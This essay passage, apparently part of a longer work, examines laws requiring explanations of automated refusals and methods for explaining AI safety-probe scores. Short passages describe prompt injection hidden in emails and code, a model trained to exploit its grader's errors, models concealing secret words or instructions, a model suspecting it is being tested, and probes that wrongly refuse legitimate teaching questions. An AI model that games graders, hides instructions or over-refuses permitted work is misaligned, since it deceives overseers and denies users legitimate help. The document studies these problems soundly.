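Very few users will go to court over a restriction, so most depend on the statements that platforms send routinely. Platforms must also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database run by the Commission. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined the 353 million records that the eight largest social networks submitted in its first 100 days. That is about 41 every second, too many for people to write each explanation individually. They found that the networks only partly followed the database's purpose and structure, and that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent. X's records had the most inconsistencies.

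Kaushal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Automated Transparency* (2024), after analysing 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but continuing problems with compliance, because the database gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose. A platform can fill in the required fields with stock phrases and tell the user almost nothing about their own post. If chatbot companies also had to send statements, they would be tempted to do the same, and an opaque score would make it easier because they would have no specific explanation to give instead.

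The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for this. In 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta that partly concern the duty to give reasons when Facebook and Instagram demote political content. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that neither network's appeal system appeared to let users submit explanations or supporting evidence. The teacher would need to submit her lesson plan, which is her best evidence. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching other duties, which concerned its paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers.

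The courts have yet to clarify whether users can enforce the Act themselves, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025). Mekić persuaded a judge that X had breached Article 17, but the remedies he won in that case were based on his contract and on the duty to provide a point of contact.

### Florida's "thorough rationale" and Texas's appeals

In 2021 two American states tried to require explanations from social networks, as part of laws meant to stop them from suppressing political opinions. Florida's SB 7072 was the more demanding. Within seven days of censoring a user's post, a platform had to send a written notice with a "thorough rationale" for the decision. The platform also had to explain how it became aware of the post, including "a thorough explanation of the algorithms used" to flag it. Users could claim up to $100,000 for some violations. A company that had acted on a probe's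 score could describe how it trained the probe, but would struggle to provide a thorough rationale for a particular decision.

Texas's law, HB 20, required much less. A platform that removed a post for breaking its rules had to tell the user, explain the reason and allow an appeal, which it generally had to decide within 14 working days. "Your post broke our rule on weapons" might be enough. The Texas law relies on the appeal to correct mistakes and does not expose the method behind them, as Florida's would have.

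Neither law was written for chatbots. Texas's law covers services where people post material for other users. Florida's definition of a platform is broader and includes search engines, but its notice requirement applies to content a user has posted, and a private question to a chatbot hardly counts as posted content.

The technology associations NetChoice and CCIA challenged both laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, blocked most of SB 7072, including the requirement that platforms give a thorough rationale for each removal. The court noted that YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. It reasoned that the requirement could discourage platforms from moderating at all, since they had $100,000 at stake and only vague words such as "thorough" for guidance. The court let several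 general disclosure rules stand, including a duty to publish moderation standards.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld HB 20 a few months later. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026), the court regarded moderation as censorship rather than speech. It also found that the notice and appeal rules did not unduly burden the platforms, which already did much of what the law required.

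The US Supreme Court set both rulings aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Kagan wrote for the court that neither appeals court had properly considered everything the laws covered, from news feeds to direct messages. The lower courts would have to decide, for each service covered by the explanation rules, whether the required disclosures unduly burden the platform's own expression. Kagan added that selecting and arranging posts for a feed is protected expression, so the Fifth Circuit's view of moderation was wrong at least for feeds.

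Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human being makes a constitutionally protected expressive choice when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out for itself what is hateful. The same question could apply to a probe. A company that can't say why it refused the teacher may find it harder to argue that the refusal expressed its opinion. But it could reply that people chose the training examples and the threshold, and decided to avoid dangerous subjects.

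*Moody* did not decide whether either explanation rule is valid. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to establish which services the law covers and how it affects them. Two months earlier, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, another appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court held that those reports forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A rule requiring a short factual notice, such as "an automated biology check stopped this answer," should be easier to defend, because the notice expresses no opinion and takes little effort to send. Florida's requirement of a thorough rationale would be much harder to defend.

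### Complaints in Britain

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 relies on complaints rather than statements of reasons. Services where users share content with each other must let users complain if the provider removes their content or restricts their account because it considers the content illegal. The provider must take appropriate action if the complaint is justified. Search services have a parallel duty to the owners of websites that disappear from the results, but not to the people searching.

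The regulator Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers services where users can share AI-generated material or their own chatbots with other users, as well as AI tools that search more than one website or database. Under the Act as passed, a chatbot that only answers one person's questions, without searching the web, generally falls outside these duties.

A British teacher whose chatbot searches the web would gain little from being covered. She doesn't own a website that has disappeared from the search results, and the company hasn't removed anything she shared. She could complain if the chatbot showed her something illegal, but not if it refused to tell her about tetanus.

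## Rights against automated decisions, and courts facing unexplained scores

Data protection law may help the biology teacher more, because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a host, a platform or a search engine. The GDPR, the EU law under which Danny Mekić won an explanation from X, covers almost any company that handles personal data about people in the EU. Her rights against the decision depend on how the company made it and how badly it affects her.

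### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

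A refusal triggered by a probe is solely automated, and adding a second model doesn't change that. The decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if a person plays a meaningful part in it. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, this person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in 2023, after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts because its systems had flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. A reviewer at a chatbot company who saw a score of 0.73 but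 not the conversation would have no better basis for overruling the score.

In a related case, the court ordered Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to give drivers meaningful information about the "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work. The court rejected the companies' argument that such explanations would endanger their trade secrets. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that Uber was also fined €825 million over automated decisions.

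The teacher will have more trouble showing a significant effect. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Under the authorities' guidelines, significance depends on how much a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. Refusing one question about tetanus, when a less capable model can answer it, almost certainly does not qualify. A ban that costs a freelance programmer $20,000 of work should qualify. A toxicologist whose questions the system refuses every day is somewhere in between, and no court has ruled on such a case.

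### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks and other businesses a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

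The EU's Court of Justice disagreed with that last point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody invokes the right.

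As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome rested on a finding of fact about how banks used the scores. The facts look very different for a probe that triggers a second check. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the full system flagged only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had found suspicious. A bank that rejected one in 110 applicants with low scores would hardly be drawing strongly on those scores. The decision in such a cascade is therefore probably the final block, not the probe's score. When a probe's score alone triggers refusals, every score above the threshold leads to one, so the score and the decision are practically the same.

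Whether Article 22 then applies depends on what the user loses:

| What happens | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe pauses an answer and a second model clears it | Yes | No, a few seconds' delay | No |
| The probe alone refuses one question | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A second model confirms the flag and the system refuses | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
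| The system bans an account that someone needs for work | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| A person bans that account, but approves nearly every flag | In practice, yes, if the review is a formality | Probably | Probably, after SCHUFA and Uber |

The ruling matters more when one company acts on another's score. Suppose the teacher uses a lesson-planning app built on Claude, and the app's maker suspends everyone whose questions Claude refuses three times. The maker knows only that the refusals concerned "bio", and Anthropic could reply that it never suspended anyone. The judges were worried about a similar gap. If suspension nearly always followed, and affected the teacher seriously enough, she could argue that Anthropic's flags were the decision and that Anthropic owed her the explanation.

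### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation has to contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency cited trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

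A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description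 of every step meets this standard, and the company must still provide an explanation when the mechanism is complex.

The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company could do this for a probe by removing words from the teacher's question and recalculating the score, even if nobody knows what the probe responds to. In the earlier worked example, which scored three tokens and kept only the highest score, the question got 0.73. Without "tetanus" it would score about 0.62, still above the threshold of 0.5, and without "toxin" as well, about 0.02. (In a real model, removing a word would also change the activations for the words after it.) The company could then truthfully tell her that her question would have passed if it had mentioned neither tetanus nor toxins.

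This explanation is short, intelligible and about her own data. It lets her reply that both words belong in a school lesson. But it doesn't tell her which principle the company applied, and the company may not have one beyond the weights. It's uncertain whether a court would accept the explanation, because the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned credit profiles. Their inputs are facts such as age and address, and a person can at least understand what it means to be older or to live elsewhere.

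The word "actually" could also cause trouble for companies with a second monitor. Suppose a text model writes a sensible paragraph about why the teacher's question is dangerous, but the system combines the model's verdict with a probe's score, and the score decides the outcome. If Article 22 applied, sending her only the paragraph would leave out part of the procedure. CK had also received an account of her profile that didn't match the one behind the refusal.

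The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy for some of the information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This would help the teacher if the company were hiding the rules behind its biology filter, because a judge could read them and decide whether the teacher needed to see them. It would help much less with the probe, because a judge would understand its hundreds of thousands of weights no better than the teacher would.

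No one asked the Court of Justice whether a €10 phone contract was significant enough for Article 22. The Austrian courts had already ordered the explanation, and the case proceeded on that basis. Still, the case suggests that the loss need not be very large for Article 22 to apply.

Even if Article 22 doesn't cover the refusal, the teacher can request a copy of her personal data under the general right of access. CJEU case law extends data protection rights to data that a company generates about a person. She might therefore obtain her score of 0.73, if the company kept it, without any explanation of what it meant.

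### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new version would set out when automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also make the contract exception easier to use. At present, the fact that a human could make a decision just as effectively can count against a company's claim that it needed to automate it. Under the proposal, that fact alone would not defeat the claim.

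Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the Uber drivers' case and concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's legal position. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that human intervention could become a formality. The Commission says it wants legal certainty and lower costs for businesses, not weaker protection.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has partly backed away from the proposed change to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, again describes the article as a right, but its explanatory text still lets a company automate a decision that a human could make. The user would keep the right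 to demand human intervention, so a banned programmer could still insist that somebody read her conversations.

The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might then reject a request from someone gathering evidence to sue over lost income. The June draft appears to focus instead on whether the company can show abusive intent.

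The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament had none four days after the Council's agreement, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on data protection and online privacy. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. The existing Article 22 applies until a deal is reached.

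### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also creates a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output.

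But it applies only to systems on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. A monitor that screens questions to a general chatbot is not on the list. The education entries don't cover the teacher's case because they concern systems that admit, assess, place or supervise students, not systems that help a teacher prepare a class. She might have a claim if an exam board used a probe to detect cheating.

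The timing is also uncertain. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports a plan to postpone certain obligations for the listed systems until 2 December 2027. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) confirms that the EU has since adopted the AI part of its simplification package. Article 86 depends on the list but is not one of the obligations for high-risk systems. People may still find it hard to use before those obligations apply.

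### Air passengers and Houston's teachers

The EU's Court of Justice considered opaque flags more directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights group had challenged a system in which airlines send booking data to police units, which search databases for the passengers and compare their bookings with predetermined criteria for suspicious travel. The court upheld the system but interpreted the law behind it narrowly. It noted that human reviewers had found at least five in six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches, and it required a person to review each match before the police act on it.

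The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention and review, because the criteria had to be predetermined. It also objected that such technology can be so opaque that nobody can understand why a program flagged a particular passenger, a concern that applies directly to probes. The reviewer then cannot properly check the match, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. Passengers need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue.

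A probe with fixed weights is just as hard to understand as one that changes every night, so the concern about remedies applies to both. A chatbot company could still argue that its probe doesn't learn while in use, since the weights stay fixed until engineers retrain it. That may put the probe outside the ruling's literal terms, and the ruling concerned public authorities, not companies.

An American court faced a similar problem in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS, which compared their pupils' test results with the results it predicted. The district aimed to remove most of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS, the company that ran the system, treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets, and the teachers had no way to check their scores. The district acknowledged that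 correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis, which could change everyone else's.

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because, without a way to check their scores, they risked losing their jobs by mistake. He thought that if a public body's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to stop using it for such decisions, rather than to make SAS reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

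The biology teacher could obtain the same right to verify her score, but it would not help her much. The company could rerun the probe on her saved question, in front of a neutral expert if necessary, and show that the score was 0.73 again. Verification can catch typing errors and faulty code, but her complaint is that the probe scores toxicology as poisoning, so even a correctly calculated score measures the wrong thing. The Houston teachers made a similar argument in a separate claim that EVAAS was a poor measure of teaching. They lost that claim because the US Constitution lets governments use fairly crude measures as long as these have some rational connection to a legitimate goal.

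### How much process is enough

American courts usually decide how much process a person is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. He argued that they should have given him a hearing before they stopped the payments. The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
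- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

The test doesn't bind a private company, but it is useful for assessing the teacher's case. Her interest is small because she loses ten minutes, or perhaps gets the worse of two answers.

The risk of a mistake is high, though this depends on how one counts. The same problem arose in Eldridge's case, where the two sides proposed reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed furthest. For the teacher, the relevant figure is the 96.5% of flags that were wrong in the earlier base-rate example, because the test concerns the people who lose something.

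Notifying flagged users would reduce that risk at almost no cost, as would an inexpensive automated second check, which could clear most of the false flags. Human review is more expensive. A service with a billion exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05% would have 500,000 flags to read each day. At a minute each, that would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. In early 2026, 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned appealed. If only that share of flagged users asked for a review, about 37 people could handle the requests. More users would probably ask if the process were quick, and attackers would ask too.

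The company has an interest in avoiding these costs and a far more important one in preventing a catastrophe. Requiring it to answer first and investigate later would defeat the monitor's purpose. The test therefore suggests that the company may refuse the teacher immediately, provided it tells her, runs a second check and has someone read her question if she asks. Explaining the score is less important, because once a person has read the lesson plan, an account of the activations would do little to make the decision in her case more accurate, though it might reveal an error that affects thousands of other people.

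The balance is different for the freelance programmer facing a ban. Her loss is large, and a company that has already refused the dangerous request can usually wait a few days before closing the account. Eldridge lost his case, but he had received more notice and explanation than many banned users get. Before stopping his benefits, officials wrote to him with their reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He wrote back to dispute one of their statements about his health, which he could do only because they had told him what they believed.

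### The reasons American lenders must give

American credit law is stricter about reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to achieve a qualifying score or cite its internal standards. A chatbot company that had only a probe's score could truthfully give the teacher little more than that kind of explanation.

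The regulation's official commentary says a lender can find the reasons behind a score by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, then reporting the factors on which she fell furthest short. Lenders may use other methods that produce similar results. They don't have to explain why a factor matters, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the applicant cannot see what her address has to do with repaying a loan.

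Engineers could run the same calculation on a probe. For the three-token example, the notice would read "principal reason: first activation", which would give the teacher nothing to correct. Credit reasons are useful because they name factors that refer to facts about the applicant, so she can correct a record that says she has lived at her address for nine months when she has lived there for nine years.

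In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, said in a circular that a lender may not use a model too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance does not remove it. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing the regulation's rules on discrimination, but did not propose changing the duty to give reasons.

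American credit law also differs from the Digital Services Act. Under the Act, a company could give a reason that a reviewer found afterwards by reading the message. A lender has to report the factors it actually considered, so a reason found afterwards would not satisfy the rule if the decision was based on a probe's score.

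## Can a true explanation be produced afterwards?

Whether a company using a probe could meet the standard for American lenders depends on what the teacher wants explained. She might ask about the rule (what the company forbids), the decision (why her question fell under the rule) or the score (what in the activations raised it).

| What she asks about | A possible answer | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
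| The rule | "We restrict detailed questions about toxins." | Whoever wrote the policy |
| The decision | "You asked how two nerve toxins act on muscles." | A person or a model that reads the question |
| The score | "The words 'tetanus toxin' raised it above the limit." | Someone who experiments on the probe |

A true answer to one of these questions can be a false answer to another. Suppose the probe reacted mainly to how she phrased her request for an explanation, because many of the harmful training examples had similar phrasing. A second model reads her question and writes that it concerns nerve toxins, a restricted subject. That correctly states the rule and why her question falls under it, but it is wrong as an explanation of the score. The second model had no way to detect this error because it had no access to the activations or the weights.

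Sometimes the second model will find no reason for the flag. Zenity Labs compared its probe on Llama 3.1 8B with the same model asked to judge the text in words. When attackers hid instructions in emails, code or tables, the probe at its stricter setting caught 53.1% of cases and the written judgement caught 7.1%. The probe also flagged slightly fewer harmless prompts. The written judgement did better on openly harmful requests, catching 85.2% to the probe's 64.7%. The lab suspects that the model detects something malicious but has trouble putting it into words. If so, a text model asked to justify such a flag would either find no reason or make one up.

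### Which words raised the score

The most direct way to explain the score is to divide it among the words. The engineer uses the activations and the probe's weights to calculate each token's contribution. For a linear probe that averages over the tokens, these contributions add up exactly to the score before the bias is added. In the earlier three-token example, "tetanus" contributes 1.33, "toxin" 1.17 and "pupils" −0.33.

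Other scoring rules have no single correct division. If the system keeps only the highest-scoring token, these methods are all reasonable, and they disagree:

| Method | "tetanus" | "toxin" | "pupils" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all the credit to the highest-scoring token | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete one word at a time and record the drop | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average what each word adds, over every order of adding them | 2.42 | 1.92 | −0.33 |

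The last method, called the Shapley value, comes from game theory. An empty question counts as zero in these figures. If the teacher deleted "tetanus", the system would still flag her question because of "toxin", even though the top row attributes none of the flag to "toxin". The middle row makes both words look nearly harmless, because removing one has little effect while the other remains. Each row is calculated correctly, but the teacher would draw a different conclusion from each.

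Even the exact version can point to the wrong word, because a language model computes each token's activations from that token and all the tokens before it. A high number at "toxin" may reflect a phrase from the start of the conversation.

### The smallest change that would have passed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Instead of describing how a system works, the company tells the person what would have changed the result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 and says it would have agreed at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an alternative input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

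λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's output for the alternative, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how far the alternative is from the real input x. Raising λ gives more weight to matching the wanted output.

The search has to run over something the person can understand, so a company should search over wordings rather than activations. In the three-token example, the smallest change to the activations for "tetanus" that brings the token down to the threshold is from (2, 0.5, 1) to about (1.62, 0.69, 0.90). No one knows which sentence would produce those numbers, or whether any would. A forty-word question has about a trillion combinations of deleted words, so a program would try deleting whole phrases and attachments first and might miss the smallest change.

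Anything this method finds is certain to be true in one respect, because the company has run the probe on the changed version and seen the result. None of the other methods produces anything as easy to verify.

But there may be many such changes. The teacher's question might pass without "tetanus" and "toxin", with "illness" in their place, or with a sentence about her class added. The company chooses which change to report, and could pick the one that makes its monitor look most sensible. An honestly chosen change can also expose a fault in the monitor. When McKenzie and colleagues removed "emergency" from a message about emergency exit doors, their probe's verdict flipped. The person who wrote that message would learn little about any rule from this, but would have good reason to complain.

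Since the exact edit would also help attackers, the company might name the passage and withhold the wording.

### Features with names

A list of activations would make a better explanation if its parts had names. Engineers try to find parts they can name by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are the features that Zenity Labs used. People or another model study the texts in which a feature is strongest, then name it.

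For a linear probe this gives a real decomposition of the score. If the activations are x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e, where each d is a feature, each f is its strength and e is whatever the dictionary failed to capture, then

w·x = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

Suppose the score of 4 for "tetanus" is the sum of a feature for questions about poisons (2.5), a feature for classrooms (−0.5) and the leftover e (2). The company could tell the teacher that the poison feature raised the score and the classroom feature lowered it. It would also have to admit that half the total came from the leftover, which has no name.

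The names are also a weak point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say these dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. They gave automated auditors a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known errors in its grading system. The features showed the auditors some of the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. A teacher could likewise get a list of true details that leaves out the one that mattered.

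Zenity Labs did not decompose its probe's score in this way. It listed the features that a second classifier found in its made-up bomb prompt, such as one for requests that the AI play a robot. A rough list is useful for the lab's goal of diagnosing flags without reading conversations, which some customers don't like sharing with an outside security company.

Even with better names, the features wouldn't explain the block to the user, because they belong to the second classifier and the probe made the decision. The two could classify the same prompt as malicious for quite different reasons. To give the user the reasons behind the block, the lab would have to apply the sum above to the original probe or use the feature classifier to make the decision.

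### Putting activations into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. They inserted the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after the activations.

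To measure accuracy, they used models with secrets that didn't appear in the text. Twenty had learned to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It identified concealed instructions that models were following 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also taught models facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It got facts such as the person's favourite food right about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

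These are hard tests, and an oracle would presumably do much better at identifying the subject of the teacher's question. But success there would mean less because, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. It would then give no more insight into the score than a monitor that reads the text directly.

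Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles, which were not trained to express doubt, often guess wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler method and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a story about how memorable a brand name was. They add that an oracle can build a false answer around what the question mentions. An engineer who asks whether the teacher's activations suggest a weapon may therefore get a plausible yes only because the question mentioned one.

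Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations without needing a question about them. One model turns the activations for a single token into a few short passages of text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction closer to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that it relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

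The team measured the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, so they also ran five tests with known answers. Results improved with training, sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

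They then had another model pick out each claim about the original text and check it. False claims appeared "at a substantial rate", and further training didn't reduce that rate. Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject. For example, the autoencoder described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true.

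These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way. The team could show that the descriptions changed in the expected direction. For instance, the descriptions mentioned tests less often when the team made test prompts more realistic. In one test, though, the model suspected it was being tested, and the autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and apparently missed the relevant part.

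Explaining a single short question takes fairly little computing. At about 500 tokens of description for each token, a forty-token question would produce about 20,000 tokens of text. A company couldn't do this for all its traffic, but it could for the few people who appeal.

The teacher needs to know what the probe responded to, and even a perfect description of the activations would leave that out. The activations at "toxin" encode the topic, the language, the tone and probably much about the next word. The probe uses only the part that its weights pick out, and neither an oracle nor an autoencoder uses those weights. A description could correctly mention both a poison and a classroom without revealing which of them the probe responded to.

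Editing the description may be a way around this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written poem and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations changed the rhyme about half the time. A company could delete "poison" from the description of the teacher's question, rebuild the activations and rerun the probe. A lower score would be evidence that the poison mattered. But the reconstruction captures only 60% to 80% of the variance, and the probe could rely on the part that is lost.

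### Removing the supposed cause

That proposal is a faithfulness test. An explanation of a score is faithful if it identifies what actually affected the score. A tester can check this by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the score changes. The tester should also remove something else of the same size, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect.

In a 2026 audit, an independent researcher applied this test to a probe for whether a model believes it is under observation. The probe separated the two kinds of conversation perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When the researcher removed a single tag from the prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance. Removing a random stretch of the same length made little difference. The probe was detecting the tag, so "the model thinks someone is watching" would have been a false explanation of every one of its correct answers.

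The same researcher then tested a pattern in the activations that earlier work had linked to refusals. If d is the pattern's direction, scaled to length 1, the tester removes it by computing

x′ = x − (x·d)d

and lets the model continue with x′. Refusals fell from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed them by 2 percentage points. So the model really did rely on this pattern when it refused. For a published probe that detects deception, the researcher could reach no such verdict, because its developers had not reported whether its direction affects what the model does.

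Another set of experiments that year turned the removal test into a routine check and applied it to 22 cases across four families of open models, with directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The check found a direction that the model relied on in 17 cases and raised an alarm in the other 5. Good detection did not guarantee that the model relied on a direction. On Google's Gemma 2, a probe made by subtracting average activations could recognise refusals, but removing its direction made refusals 3 points more common instead of less. After the experimenter corrected for a confounding pattern, removal cut refusals by 17 points. The experimenter set the check's cut-off using the same 22 cases, so its perfect record needs confirming on new ones.

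A probe can fail this check and still be a good monitor, because it can use any pattern that reliably accompanies harmful requests, whether or not the model uses that pattern. But the check limits what a company may say. The company can say "Your question resembled our harmful examples" without evidence about the model's reasoning, but it needs such evidence to say "The model recognised your question as dangerous", and a high AUROC isn't enough.

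The tests also have weaknesses. Deleting words can change the score simply because the remaining sentence is unlike anything in the training data. When a tester removes a direction at one layer, later layers may rebuild it, making a real cause look irrelevant.

### Giving users a reason that may be false

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

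The team is mostly concerned with misconduct by the model, not with questions about tetanus. It sees these methods as urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An error-prone monitor can still be worth running to detect misconduct, since it may catch something other monitors miss and a person can investigate the alarm. When a user is given a wrong explanation, however, there is no later stage at which it would be corrected.

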